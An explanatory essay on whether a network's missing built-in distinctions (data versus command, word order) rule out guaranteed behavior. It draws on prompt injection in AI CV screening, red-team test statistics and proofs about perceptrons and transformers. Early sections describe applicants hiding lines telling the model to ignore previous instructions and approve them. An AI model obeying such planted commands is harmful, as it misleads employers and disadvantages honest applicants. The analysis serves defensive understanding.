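# Arguments from What a Neural Network Lacks to What It Cannot Be Guaranteed to Do

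## What the argument says and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on numbers adjusted by training, rather than on rules written by a programmer. One argument about these networks recurs in computer security, philosophy and AI safety research. The argument is that the network has no built-in way to tell two things apart, so nobody can guarantee any behavior that depends on telling them apart.

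Suppose a recruiter screens applications with a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The recruiter's software gives the model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model does so, the hidden line is a prompt injection, which is text supplied as material to process that the model follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this example and concludes that such attacks quite possibly "may never be totally mitigated", because a language model makes "no inherent distinction" between data and instruction.

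Some applicants do this. *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), which The Star reprinted from The New York Times, describes a British recruiter who found such a line, in white type, only after turning all the text in a CV black. The hiring platform Greenhouse, which handles about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained such a trick. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, though that figure may include an older trick, the use of invisible keywords such as "Microsoft Excel".

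Without the CV, the argument has this form:

> The substrate lacks distinction D. Behavior B depends on D. Therefore nobody can guarantee B.

The substrate is whatever engineers fix before training: the network's architecture, the format of its input and the operations it can perform. The argument needs a further step, here called the linking premise, to get from a gap in the substrate to a conclusion about behavior. People who use the argument often leave this step unstated.

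The conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean that no setting of the network's numbers would make the recruiter's model ignore every planted command. It could mean that such a setting exists but training does not reliably find it. Or it could mean that some model may already ignore every planted command but nobody can certify that it does. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

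Three versions of the argument get most of the attention:

- **Data and command.** A language model receives its orders and its reading matter as one run of text, with nothing in the network that keeps them apart. Nobody, therefore, can prevent prompt injection.
- **Truth and fluency.** Training teaches a network which words are likely to come next, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. On this view models must sometimes make things up, however good they become.
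- **Belief and goal.** A network has no separate compartments for what it represents as true and for what it works towards, only one mass of numbers. Proponents conclude that nobody can fix a model's aims, or check them.

### How a language model turns text into more text

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example of a model that is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. Software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

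The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a number. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt with a short instruction to be a helpful assistant, followed by a user's question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The prompt becomes a row of 29 numbers. The full stop is always 13, and the word "and" is 326. The network then replaces each number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that acts like a position on a map, with tokens of similar meaning close together.

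The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and passes the results on. One large model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, has 405 billion weights and other trainable numbers.

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture built around an operation called attention, which lets the representation of one token draw on others. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the previous year's draft of the same book, explain it with a pair of sentences. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken. Change "tired" to "wide" and "it" means the road. When the network processes "it", attention mixes in information from earlier words, here mainly "chicken" and "road". In simplified form, the result for the token at position i is a weighted sum:

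> aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, over all positions j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the list of numbers for the token at position j, and αᵢⱼ is the share that this token contributes. The shares depend on the text and, in a full transformer, on the trained weights, but the condition j ≤ i depends on neither. It restricts every token to itself and earlier tokens, so the network processes "it" without access to "tired" or "wide".

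A model with fixed weights is a mathematical function. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) write it as M: V^C → Δ(V), where V is the vocabulary of tokens, C is the number of tokens the model takes in at once, and Δ(V) is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. The function has a single input, which contains both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV.

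### How training changes the weights

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token across billions of words of text. After each wrong prediction, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. The weights come to encode much knowledge about grammar and the world, but a pretrained model is a poor assistant. In an example Jurafsky and Martin cite, researchers asked an early pretrained model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It produced another request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," since a list of similar requests is a plausible continuation of the prompt.

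Later stages deal with that. In instruction tuning, the model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked, and makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, in which the training program rewards correct responses. Every stage adjusts the weights, but none changes the rule about earlier and later tokens or gives the function a second input.

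Chat models also depend on a convention for labeling who is speaking in each part of the text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trace its history in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Around 2020, users who wanted an answer from a model learned to type "User:" before their question and "Assistant:" after it, because text laid out as a dialogue tends to continue with a reply. With ChatGPT's release in 2022, this habit became role tags, special markers that the provider's software inserts around each segment of the prompt. One tag marks the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Others mark the user's messages, the model's own answers, its private reasoning, and the output of tools such as a web search. The tags are supposed to establish authority as well as structure. The system prompt should outrank the user, and the model should treat tool output as information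 and take no orders from it, but the model still receives all of these segments as a single sequence.

### Four places where a distinction can live

"The network has no such distinction" can therefore refer to any of several places where a distinction might exist. It can be built into the architecture, as the one between earlier and later tokens is. It can be in the trained weights, where no one put it deliberately and where it may be hard to find. The input format can carry it, as role tags do when they mark where a tool's output begins. It can also be in ordinary software around the model, which controls what text goes in and what happens to the text that comes out.

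A **built-in distinction** is a difference that the substrate marks whatever the weights are. Word order is an example, because a transformer of the kind just described treats earlier and later words differently throughout training, even at the start, when its weights are random.

A **learned distinction** is a difference that the trained weights represent and use, though the substrate does not mark it. Grammar is an example. A transformer's design has no built-in categories for verbs or objects, but Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers have found attention units in trained networks that link a direct object to its verb. In a phrase about plugging mutual funds, such a unit links "funds" back to "plug". Training on prediction alone produced these units, which do something like part of parsing.

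An **enforced distinction** is a difference that some mechanism upholds on every input, so that the network's output cannot override it. A familiar example, which involves no neural network, is a shop's website that looks up customers' surnames in a database. If the programmer pasted the customer's words into the database command, a customer could type a command instead of a surname and the database would run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language in which such commands are written. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command and the surname separate all the way to the database. David C points out that the database engine can then never interpret the surname as an instruction, whatever the customer types.

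A distinction can belong under more than one of these headings. The order of tokens is both built in and enforced, since nothing the network computes can let a later word influence the representation of an earlier one. Role tags mark the difference between a user's segment and a tool's segment in the input, before the weights do anything. This difference is also partly enforced. Ye and colleagues note that when a user of a hosted chatbot types the characters of a tag, the provider's software can break them into ordinary tokens, so the model never receives a genuine tag from that user. But this protects only the tag. Whether the model treats the text inside a tool's segment as mere information depends on the weights, so that part of the distinction is learned.

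### A guarantee and a good test record

A **behavioral guarantee** is an assurance that a stated behavior holds on every input in a stated range, or that it fails with at most a stated probability. For the recruiter's model, the range might be every CV of up to 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^2,500 possible inputs, most of them gibberish, which is too many to test.

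Developers usually have **measured reliability**, meaning how often the behavior held in tests. This is evidence about whether it will hold on other inputs, but not a guarantee. Nazeri and colleagues make the same distinction about alignment training, which they say makes unwanted outputs much rarer but does not ensure that they never occur.

A model can pass a large test even if it sometimes fails. Suppose the recruiter's supplier tests the model on 300 CVs with planted commands, chosen independently and at random from the kind that applicants really send, and the model obeys none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300. A model that fails on 1% of such CVs would therefore pass the whole test with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

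To get an upper bound on the failure rate p, statisticians find the rate at which a clean record over n trials would be just 5% likely, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For n = 300 the answer is 0.99%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, a good shortcut is p ≈ 3/n, called the "rule of three". Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, or who had not yet had a disaster themselves. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and finds that ruling out a 1% rate of harmful output with 95% confidence takes at least 299 prompts without a harmful output.

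If 1% of Greenhouse's 300 million yearly applications carried a planted command, a model that obeyed 1% of those 3 million commands would obey 30,000 a year. To lower the bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the supplier would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Small tests also do little to distinguish one low failure rate from another. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as one that fails once in 2,000.

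The bound also assumes conditions that real tests often don't meet. The trials have to be independent, and 300 rewordings of one planted sentence are closer to one trial than to 300. A prompt that passes once may also fail later, because the software picks each token partly by chance. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes tests that ran identical prompts many times under identical settings. The failure rate was about 5.5% even at temperature zero, which is meant to make the software pick the most probable token every time. With only a few repeats per prompt, the estimated rate had been close to zero.

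Finally, the test inputs have to resemble the inputs the model will receive in use, which is hard to arrange when some of the people writing them want the model to fail. Job hunters share their hidden prompts on TikTok and Reddit, and companies update their software to detect them. A random sample of last spring's CVs supports a bound on how well the model would have performed last spring, but not on how well it will perform against an applicant who keeps changing the wording until a prompt works.

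## When a missing distinction does make a behavior impossible

With its hidden step written in, the argument reads as follows:

1. The substrate does not mark distinction D.
2. Behavior B requires different responses to inputs that differ in D.
3. Nobody can guarantee that a network will respond correctly to a difference its substrate does not mark. (This is the linking premise.)
4. Therefore nobody can guarantee B.

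The conclusion follows from the three premises together, but not from the first two alone. For some very small networks, premises 1 and 2 are true and the conclusion is false. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained transformers whose computations convert into readable Python code. One task was counting. Given [1, 5, 1, 2], the network must return [2, 1, 2, 1], because 1 occurs twice and the other values once. Nothing in the untrained network makes a 1 match another 1 rather than a 5, so the network has to learn that rule in training. In an exhaustive test, five of the trained networks nevertheless gave the right answer on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols.

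Arguments with this gap are older than language models. Turing (1950) collected claims that a machine would never be kind, tell right from wrong, learn from experience or do anything really new, and remarked that "no support is usually offered for these statements". He suspected that people were generalizing from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job. More recently, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments that language models cannot have minds because of how engineers build and train them. It finds that these arguments need strong and contested claims about what history or function a mental state requires.

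Premise 3 is therefore false as it stands. But a narrower version of it is a theorem.

### Erased information

Suppose a system works in two stages. The first stage, f, turns the input into some intermediate result, and the second stage, h, produces the output from that result alone. The whole system is then g(x) = h(f(x)). If the first stage gives the same result for two different inputs, so that f(x) = f(y), then

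> g(x) = h(f(x)) = h(f(y)) = g(y)

This holds for every possible h. The second stage could be a network of any size with any training, or a person, and it would still lack the information needed to make the distinction.

Suppose a network represents three words as pairs of numbers: dog = (1, 0), bites = (0, 1), man = (1, 1). Its first stage adds up the pairs.

> dog bites man: (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2)
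>
> man bites dog: (1, 1) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (2, 2)

No second stage can determine from (2, 2) who bit whom. If its answer is random, each answer has the same probability for both sentences, so its chances of being right about the two sentences add up to at most 100%.

Now let the first stage multiply each pair by the word's position before adding.

> dog bites man: 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) + 3 × (1, 1) = (4, 5)
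>
> man bites dog: 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (0, 1) + 3 × (1, 0) = (4, 3)

The results differ, so a suitable second stage can answer correctly, though an untrained one probably won't. The weighted sum still gives some different inputs the same result. For example, "dog dog bites" and "bites bites dog" both come to (3, 3). Whether a stage erases a distinction depends on the particular pair of inputs, and in a case this small anyone can check by calculation.

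The theorem has two conditions. Everything the second stage receives must come through f, since a second route from input to output could carry the missing information. The behavior must also require different responses to the two inputs. For example, a recruiter's model that could not tell the recruiter's commands from the candidate's could still be immune to prompt injection if it ignored all commands, though it would then be useless for screening CVs.

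Some real networks meet both conditions. Attention is a weighted sum, and in its basic form the weights depend on which tokens it connects, not on their positions. Engineers usually add positional encodings, extra numbers that record each token's place. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that without any positional signal, reordering the input only reorders the outputs of every layer. The word "man" therefore gets the same internal representation in "man bites dog" and "dog bites man". *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) states the consequence for formal languages. If such a network accepts a string, it also accepts every rearrangement of that string.

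*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares the perplexity of a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, with and without positional encodings. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. The model reached 4.06 with positional encodings and 147.18 without them. More training data or a larger network of the same design would not have restored the word order, because the design without positional encodings erases it.

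### Word order without position labels

Haviv and colleagues also removed the positional encodings from decoders, the kind of transformer that chatbots use to predict the next token from the earlier ones. This time performance dropped only slightly. A decoder with 1.3 billion weights reached a perplexity of 13.10 without positional encodings and 13.05 with encodings learned in training. The best of the other schemes they tried reached 12.51, so explicit encodings help a little.

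To find out where the decoder had recovered word order, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a token's position from the network's internal activations. At the first layer, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers, the activations carried positional information, and by the middle of the network the probe was about as accurate as it was on a model with learned positional encodings.

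A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. So Haviv and colleagues also picked tokens at random and shuffled the tokens before each one. The model's average loss, which increases as the model gives the right token less probability, rose from about 4 to about 11.

The information comes from the causal mask, the rule that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the mask lets a network work out how many tokens precede each one. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, then proved that suitable weights exist. Their construction needs only one layer:

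1. Every text begins with a special start token. One entry in its embedding is 1, and the same entry is 0 for every other token.
2. Attention gives equal shares to all the tokens it can draw on. At position t there are t of them, so each gets a share of 1/t.
3. The weighted sum of that entry is therefore 1/t, because only the start token contributes anything.
4. The feedforward part of the layer, which processes each position separately, converts 1/t into t.

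If the start token is at position 1, the three words in "dog bites man" get the values 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. "Dog" gets 1/2 in that sentence and 1/4 in "man bites dog", so its representation differs between the two.

In this report's terms, position is a learned distinction in such a decoder. The substrate only restricts where attention can draw from, and engineers added that restriction to keep later words from influencing the predictions, not to encode position. No component of the network is devoted to numbering positions, so someone reasoning from a list of components would wrongly conclude that the network could not recover positions.

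The construction proves that the weights exist, but not that training finds them. When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns, their trained networks most resembled a scheme that records distances between tokens rather than one that records absolute positions.

A learned distinction can also be weaker than a built-in one. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that 1/t is a poor signal late in a long text. The values for positions 10 and 11 differ by about 0.009, while those for positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by about a millionth, so the network needs larger and larger weights to tell neighboring positions apart. In the paper's experiments, decoders without positional encodings did badly on several tasks, despite an extensive search for better training settings.

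Kazemnejad and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite. They trained decoders on problems of up to 20 units and tested them on problems of up to 40. Across ten tasks, the decoders without positional encodings ranked best overall. *A Formal Framework* traces part of the conflict to the training method. The networks with absolute encodings were trained only on early positions, so the encodings for later positions were new to them at test time. Which kind of network does better seems to depend on what the training covered.

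In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for decoders in general, prompts that differ in any way, not only in word order, almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token, which determine the next word. For any two prompts, the distance between these final states is a very smooth function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of falling in it. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. Training begins from random weights, and they show that its steps do not move the weights into that small set. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same final state.

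The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) describes pairs of long, nearly identical inputs whose final states become so close that rounding makes them equal. Nikolaou and colleagues also note that a designer could force a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. Even without a collision, two states can differ in ways that barely affect the output. But when a decoder confuses two things in a prompt of ordinary length, the reason is usually not that the architecture erased the difference.

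Software can erase the distinction between two authors before their text reaches the model. Suppose the recruiter's program joins the instruction to the CV without marking which is which. If the recruiter writes "Score this CV" and the CV begins "Approve the candidate", the model receives the same tokens as it would if the recruiter had written both sentences. Whatever its weights, the model cannot tell from those tokens who wrote the second sentence. Role tags make the token sequences different in the two cases, as long as a candidate cannot insert genuine tags.

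### Three conclusions that people run together

"Nobody can guarantee B" can mean that no weights give B, that training does not reliably find weights that do, or that nobody can certify that it has found them. If no weights give B, then training cannot find any and nobody can honestly certify them. But training or certification can also fail when such weights exist. Lee and colleagues call the corresponding abilities expressivity, trainability and verifiability, and their counting task illustrates all three.

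One of their early networks scored 100% on a sample of test sequences. A checking program then found that it failed on seven copies of the symbol 4. The right answer was seven at every position, and the network returned six. Its code showed that it had counted correctly, but its last stage could output only the answers one to six, because seven was never a correct answer in the training examples. No weights could have produced the right output from that list of answers.

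A second network with the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, all of which contained a value that occurred six or seven times. Six was on the list of answers, so the missing seven could not explain every failure, and some came from what the network had learned. The researchers added training examples with larger counts, which also put seven on the list, and retrained the networks from scratch. These were the five networks that passed the exhaustive check.

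Before that check, the only evidence was a good test record. A random test of 300 of the 335,922 inputs would have missed all 42 failures about 96% of the time. The check provided a guarantee for sequences of up to seven values, but not for sequences of eight.

Weights that compute a function can exist but be very hard to find by training. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) gives the example of parity, which is whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. Weights that compute parity exist, but training had found them only with carefully designed lessons in several stages. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) links the difficulty to the fact that changing any single digit changes the answer. Weights that compute functions like this occupy so little of the space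 of possible weights that random starting points almost always miss them.

Certification can fail even when a program's behavior is entirely fixed. Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from the replies they had already seen. The programmer could have predicted them all from the code, but an outsider who had only the replies could not.

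Writers on AI security sometimes move from the claim that a behavior cannot be guaranteed to the claim that it is impossible. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog *Schneier on Security*, calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", then concedes in the next paragraph that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible, or how much of the problem comes from how language models work and how much from how developers train them. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a three-part proof that perfect prevention is impossible without enforced separation of instructions and data. One part is that finite training "cannot certify" the required behavior, which does not by itself rule out weights that produce it.

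### Four questions to put to the argument

The examples so far suggest four questions for anyone who argues from a missing distinction.

1. *Is the distinction erased, or only unmarked?* To show that it is erased, a proponent has to produce two inputs that need different responses, together with a stage that gives the same result for both and that no information can bypass. Pointing out that no component is devoted to the distinction is not enough.

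2. *Does the claim cover all weights, or only those that training finds?* A proof about all weights will survive any improvement in training. A record of failed training runs covers the methods that people tried, and a better sequence of lessons can overturn it, as happened with parity.

3. *Does the guarantee have to come from the network, or from the whole system?* Suppose the recruiter's software accepts only a whole number from 0 to 100 from the model and throws away anything else. A planted command then cannot make the system email one candidate's CV to another, whatever the network does. It can still raise a score from 40 to 95. The same network in the same system allows a guarantee for one behavior and not for the other.

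4. *Is "not proved" being reported as "false"?* Lee's five networks already counted correctly before anyone ran the exhaustive check. Failure to certify a model is a good reason not to stake much on it, but it is not evidence that a harmful input exists. To show that the model fails, someone has to find the input or prove that there must be one.

### Brains, chairs and table salt

Without restriction, premise 3 also applies to people, because neurons carry no labels for data and command. If a missing label ruled out the behavior, a human recruiter could not read "approve this candidate" in a CV without obeying it. Recruiters do read such lines without obeying them, so the unrestricted argument proves too much.

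*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a closely related mistake, the "Redescription Fallacy", which is to deny that a system has some capacity because its operations can be described in simpler terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. On this view, the general characteristics of untrained models cannot settle many of these disputes about capacities.

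The comparison with people shows that a system can learn a distinction its basic parts do not mark, but not that the result is dependable. Schneier on Security describes a hypothetical drive-through customer who orders a meal and also asks for the contents of the cash drawer. Almost any worker would refuse, because of instinct, social experience and job training. But the essay also mentions a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, posing as a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. A defender of the argument can accept the parallel, because nobody guarantees that a restaurant manager will see through every impostor either, and banks don't rely on a clerk's judgment alone to protect a vault.

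The worker also differs from a model in a way that favors the defender. The worker hears the customer through a window and gets instructions from a manager whose face and voice are familiar, so the two sources are separate before the worker judges anything. The doubt in the Schneier essay concerns models that receive trusted commands and untrusted material through a single channel. Role tags narrow this difference, but they give a model less information about the source than a familiar face gives the worker.

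Some people commit the fallacy of composition when they argue that a network cannot distinguish truth from falsehood because no single weight or multiplication does. The fallacy is the unjustified transfer of a property from parts to a whole. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division*, trace it to an unexpressed premise that whatever applies to the parts also applies to the whole. Sometimes that is true. If every part of a chair is wooden, so is the chair. But a chair made of cheap parts can be expensive, and table salt is not poisonous even though sodium and chlorine are.

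Van Eemeren and Grootendorst conclude that a property transfers between parts and whole only if it involves no comparison with a standard and does not depend on how the parts fit together. "Wooden" meets both conditions. "Cheap" fails the first, while "poisonous" and "triangular" fail the second. Four triangles, for example, can make a rectangle. A network's ability to separate commands from data depends heavily on how its weights are arranged. Randomly shuffling a trained model's weights would almost certainly destroy the ability, even though the values themselves would be unchanged.

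The erasure theorem relies on tracing the information through the system to a point where the difference disappears, not on this kind of transfer. In the word-order example, the sum erases the order because nothing else reaches the second stage.

The opposite mistake, division, transfers a property from the whole to its parts. In Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's example, a government cabinet cannot make up its mind even though each minister is resolute, because the ministers want different things. In AI, a company might block every outgoing message with ordinary software and correctly state that its system cannot leak files by email. The company would be wrong to infer that the model inside would refuse to leak them, and this mistake could lead to a leak if the company later moved the model to a system without the block.

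### When nobody enforces the distinction

A defender of the argument can concede all this and replace premise 3 with a more modest one: if nothing enforces a distinction, and someone stands to gain by breaking it, that person will eventually find an input that does. The National Cyber Security Centre post is best read this way. David C accepts that training and clearer marking can make attacks harder, but objects that language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt. He describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old type of security flaw in which a program with special privileges is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them.

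A low failure rate gives less assurance against an adversary. The counting network discussed earlier failed on 42 of 335,922 inputs, so a user who chose inputs at random would hit a failure about once in 8,000 tries. An attacker who had noticed that long runs of one symbol can cause failures might need only a few tries.

An attacker can succeed through persistence instead of insight. If each attempt has an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then try the successful text on other people's copies of the same model. Schneier on Security adds that developers train models for the average case, while security depends on extreme outliers.

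The five retrained counting networks are an exception even to the modest premise. Nothing outside their weights enforces the difference between equal and unequal values, yet an attacker who could choose any input in the range would find no failure. That assurance was possible because there were few enough inputs to check every one. The recruiter's model faces far too many possible CVs for that, and David C warns that blocking known attack phrases helps little because there are endless ways to reword them.

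For language models, then, the premise is a forecast about attackers, and the evidence for it has to come from the results of attacks on real models. The forecast can justify caution without being certain. David C advises developers to use safeguards outside the model to limit what the whole system can do, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining security risk is unacceptable. This advice would be sound even if an existing model already resisted every planted command, as long as nobody could show that it did.

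## Proven limits of perceptrons and transformers

The best-known proof that a network's design rules out a behavior is in *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network, and the simplest one is a single threshold unit. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training can change the weights and the threshold, but no values let the unit compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

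With weights w₁ and w₂, the four possible inputs impose four conditions:

> inputs 0 and 0 must give 0: 0 ≤ θ
>
> inputs 1 and 0 must give 1: w₁ > θ
>
> inputs 0 and 1 must give 1: w₂ > θ
>
> inputs 1 and 1 must give 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition.

A perceptron's inability to compute XOR differs from the erasure of word order because the information survives. With weights 1 and 2, the four inputs give totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each input has its own total. But the unit can split the totals at only one point, and XOR needs 1 and 2 on one side and 0 and 3 on the other.

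Parity, which extends XOR to longer inputs, is 1 when the number of ones is odd. Minsky and Papert studied it in a richer perceptron, where a threshold unit takes a weighted total of the outputs of many detectors, and each detector can compute anything from its own group of inputs. They proved that parity still requires at least one detector connected to every input. Their proof averages the weighted total over all orderings of the inputs, so that the result depends only on k, the number of ones. If no detector has more than d inputs, this average is a polynomial in k of degree at most d. To give the right parity for every k from 0 to n, the number of inputs, it has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree d can cross a level at most d times, so d must be at least n.

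A hidden layer, meaning a layer of trainable units between input and output, removes the limit. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a network that Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986. It has n hidden units for n inputs, and each hidden unit adds up all the inputs. The first outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5, the second if it is above 1.5, and so on. The output unit adds the outputs of the odd-numbered hidden units and subtracts those of the even-numbered units. An input with three ones gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and an input with four gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. With two inputs, this is XOR. Rumelhart's group also showed that a network with random starting weights can learn the task.

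The 1986 network does not contradict the proofs in *Perceptrons*. The XOR proof covers networks without hidden units, and the parity proof covers detectors that are each connected to only some of the inputs. In the 1986 network, every hidden unit is connected to every input. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons to several layers would be fruitless, but they presented this as an intuitive judgment, not a theorem.

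### Parity and brackets in transformers

Half a century later, Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, asked whether transformers can compute parity and check that nested brackets of two types match. Working out the meaning of a sentence with many nested negations amounts to finding whether their number is odd or even, and nested brackets are a simple model of clauses inside clauses.

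Hahn's strongest result concerns hard attention, in which each attention unit takes information from only the highest-scoring position instead of mixing many. For any such transformer, Hahn showed how to fix a small share of the input symbols so that they capture almost all the attention. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not grow with the length of the input. In a long enough string, flipping some unfixed bit therefore changes the parity but not the output. This is the erasure argument again, with a method for finding the two colliding strings, and a similar method works for brackets.

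Hahn proved a weaker result for real transformers, which use soft attention, the weighted mixture described earlier. Changing one of n input symbols changes the final activations by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. As strings get longer, the network's outputs for odd and even strings therefore converge, and its confidence falls towards chance. But a network with almost no confidence can still be perfectly accurate if it always gives the right answer a probability of 50.001%. Hahn could not rule out such a network, and explained that proving comparable limits on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need.

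Both results are about what happens as inputs grow without limit. Hahn noted that for any fixed maximum length, some transformer handles every input up to that length correctly. Limiting the depth of nesting also helps. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved that two layers of soft attention are enough to generate correctly nested brackets up to any fixed depth, and their trained networks were nearly perfect on strings longer than those in training. People also struggle with deeply nested clauses, so the bounded task may be closer to ordinary language than the unbounded one.

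### Eight bits in one pass

In response to Hahn, Chiang and Cholak gave weights for a two-layer transformer that computes parity at every length. For the string 10110101, which has five ones, the network adds a start token at position 0, making nine positions in total.

1. The first attention layer gives equal shares to all nine positions. This produces 5/9, the average number of ones, and 1/9, the start token's share.
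2. Each position i carries the label i/9. From these three numbers, the feedforward part computes a value that is 1/9 at position 5 and exactly 0 everywhere else.
3. The second attention layer has two units, one that favors odd positions and one that favors even positions. The network subtracts the second result from the first. Since 5 is odd, the difference is positive.
4. The output stage converts the difference into a probability that the parity is odd, and any probability above 50% counts as "odd".

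The construction has one free constant, which sets how strongly the two units favor their positions. If it is 1, the probability for this string is about 50.5%. Changing the last bit to 0 leaves four ones and lowers the probability to about 49.6%. For a string of 999 bits with an odd number of ones, the probability is only about 50.00004%, so the margin shrinks with length, as Hahn's proof requires. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no mistakes.

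They also found a way around the low confidence. Transformers contain a rescaling step called layer normalization, which can enlarge a tiny difference to any desired size. Hahn's proof assumes a limit on how much any step can enlarge a difference. Software normally adds a small constant to the rescaling for numerical stability, which restores this limit, so their method requires omitting the constant.

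In practice, Chiang and Cholak reported, transformers failed to learn parity.

Their construction also uses position labels that depend on the total length of the string, which a model generating text from left to right cannot know in advance. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed this and other impractical assumptions, but used four layers instead of two. They also proved that one layer is not enough to compute parity for strings of every length. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of positions where flipping a bit changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity this is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For any one-layer transformer it grows no faster than about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. A fixed one-layer network must therefore fail once strings are long enough, though it might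 still handle all strings of eight bits.

### Threshold circuits and TC0

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in the complexity class TC0 if it has a fixed number of layers and the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

TC0 is a class of problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, up to some fixed power of that length, but the longest chain of gates from input to output must stay the same. A very large team could solve a TC0 problem in a fixed number of rounds, with everyone working at once and only counting and comparing. A transformer fits this description because a longer text gives each layer more to do in parallel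 but does not add layers. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this limit is a tradeoff for being easy to train on huge amounts of text, since training at that scale relies on parallel work.

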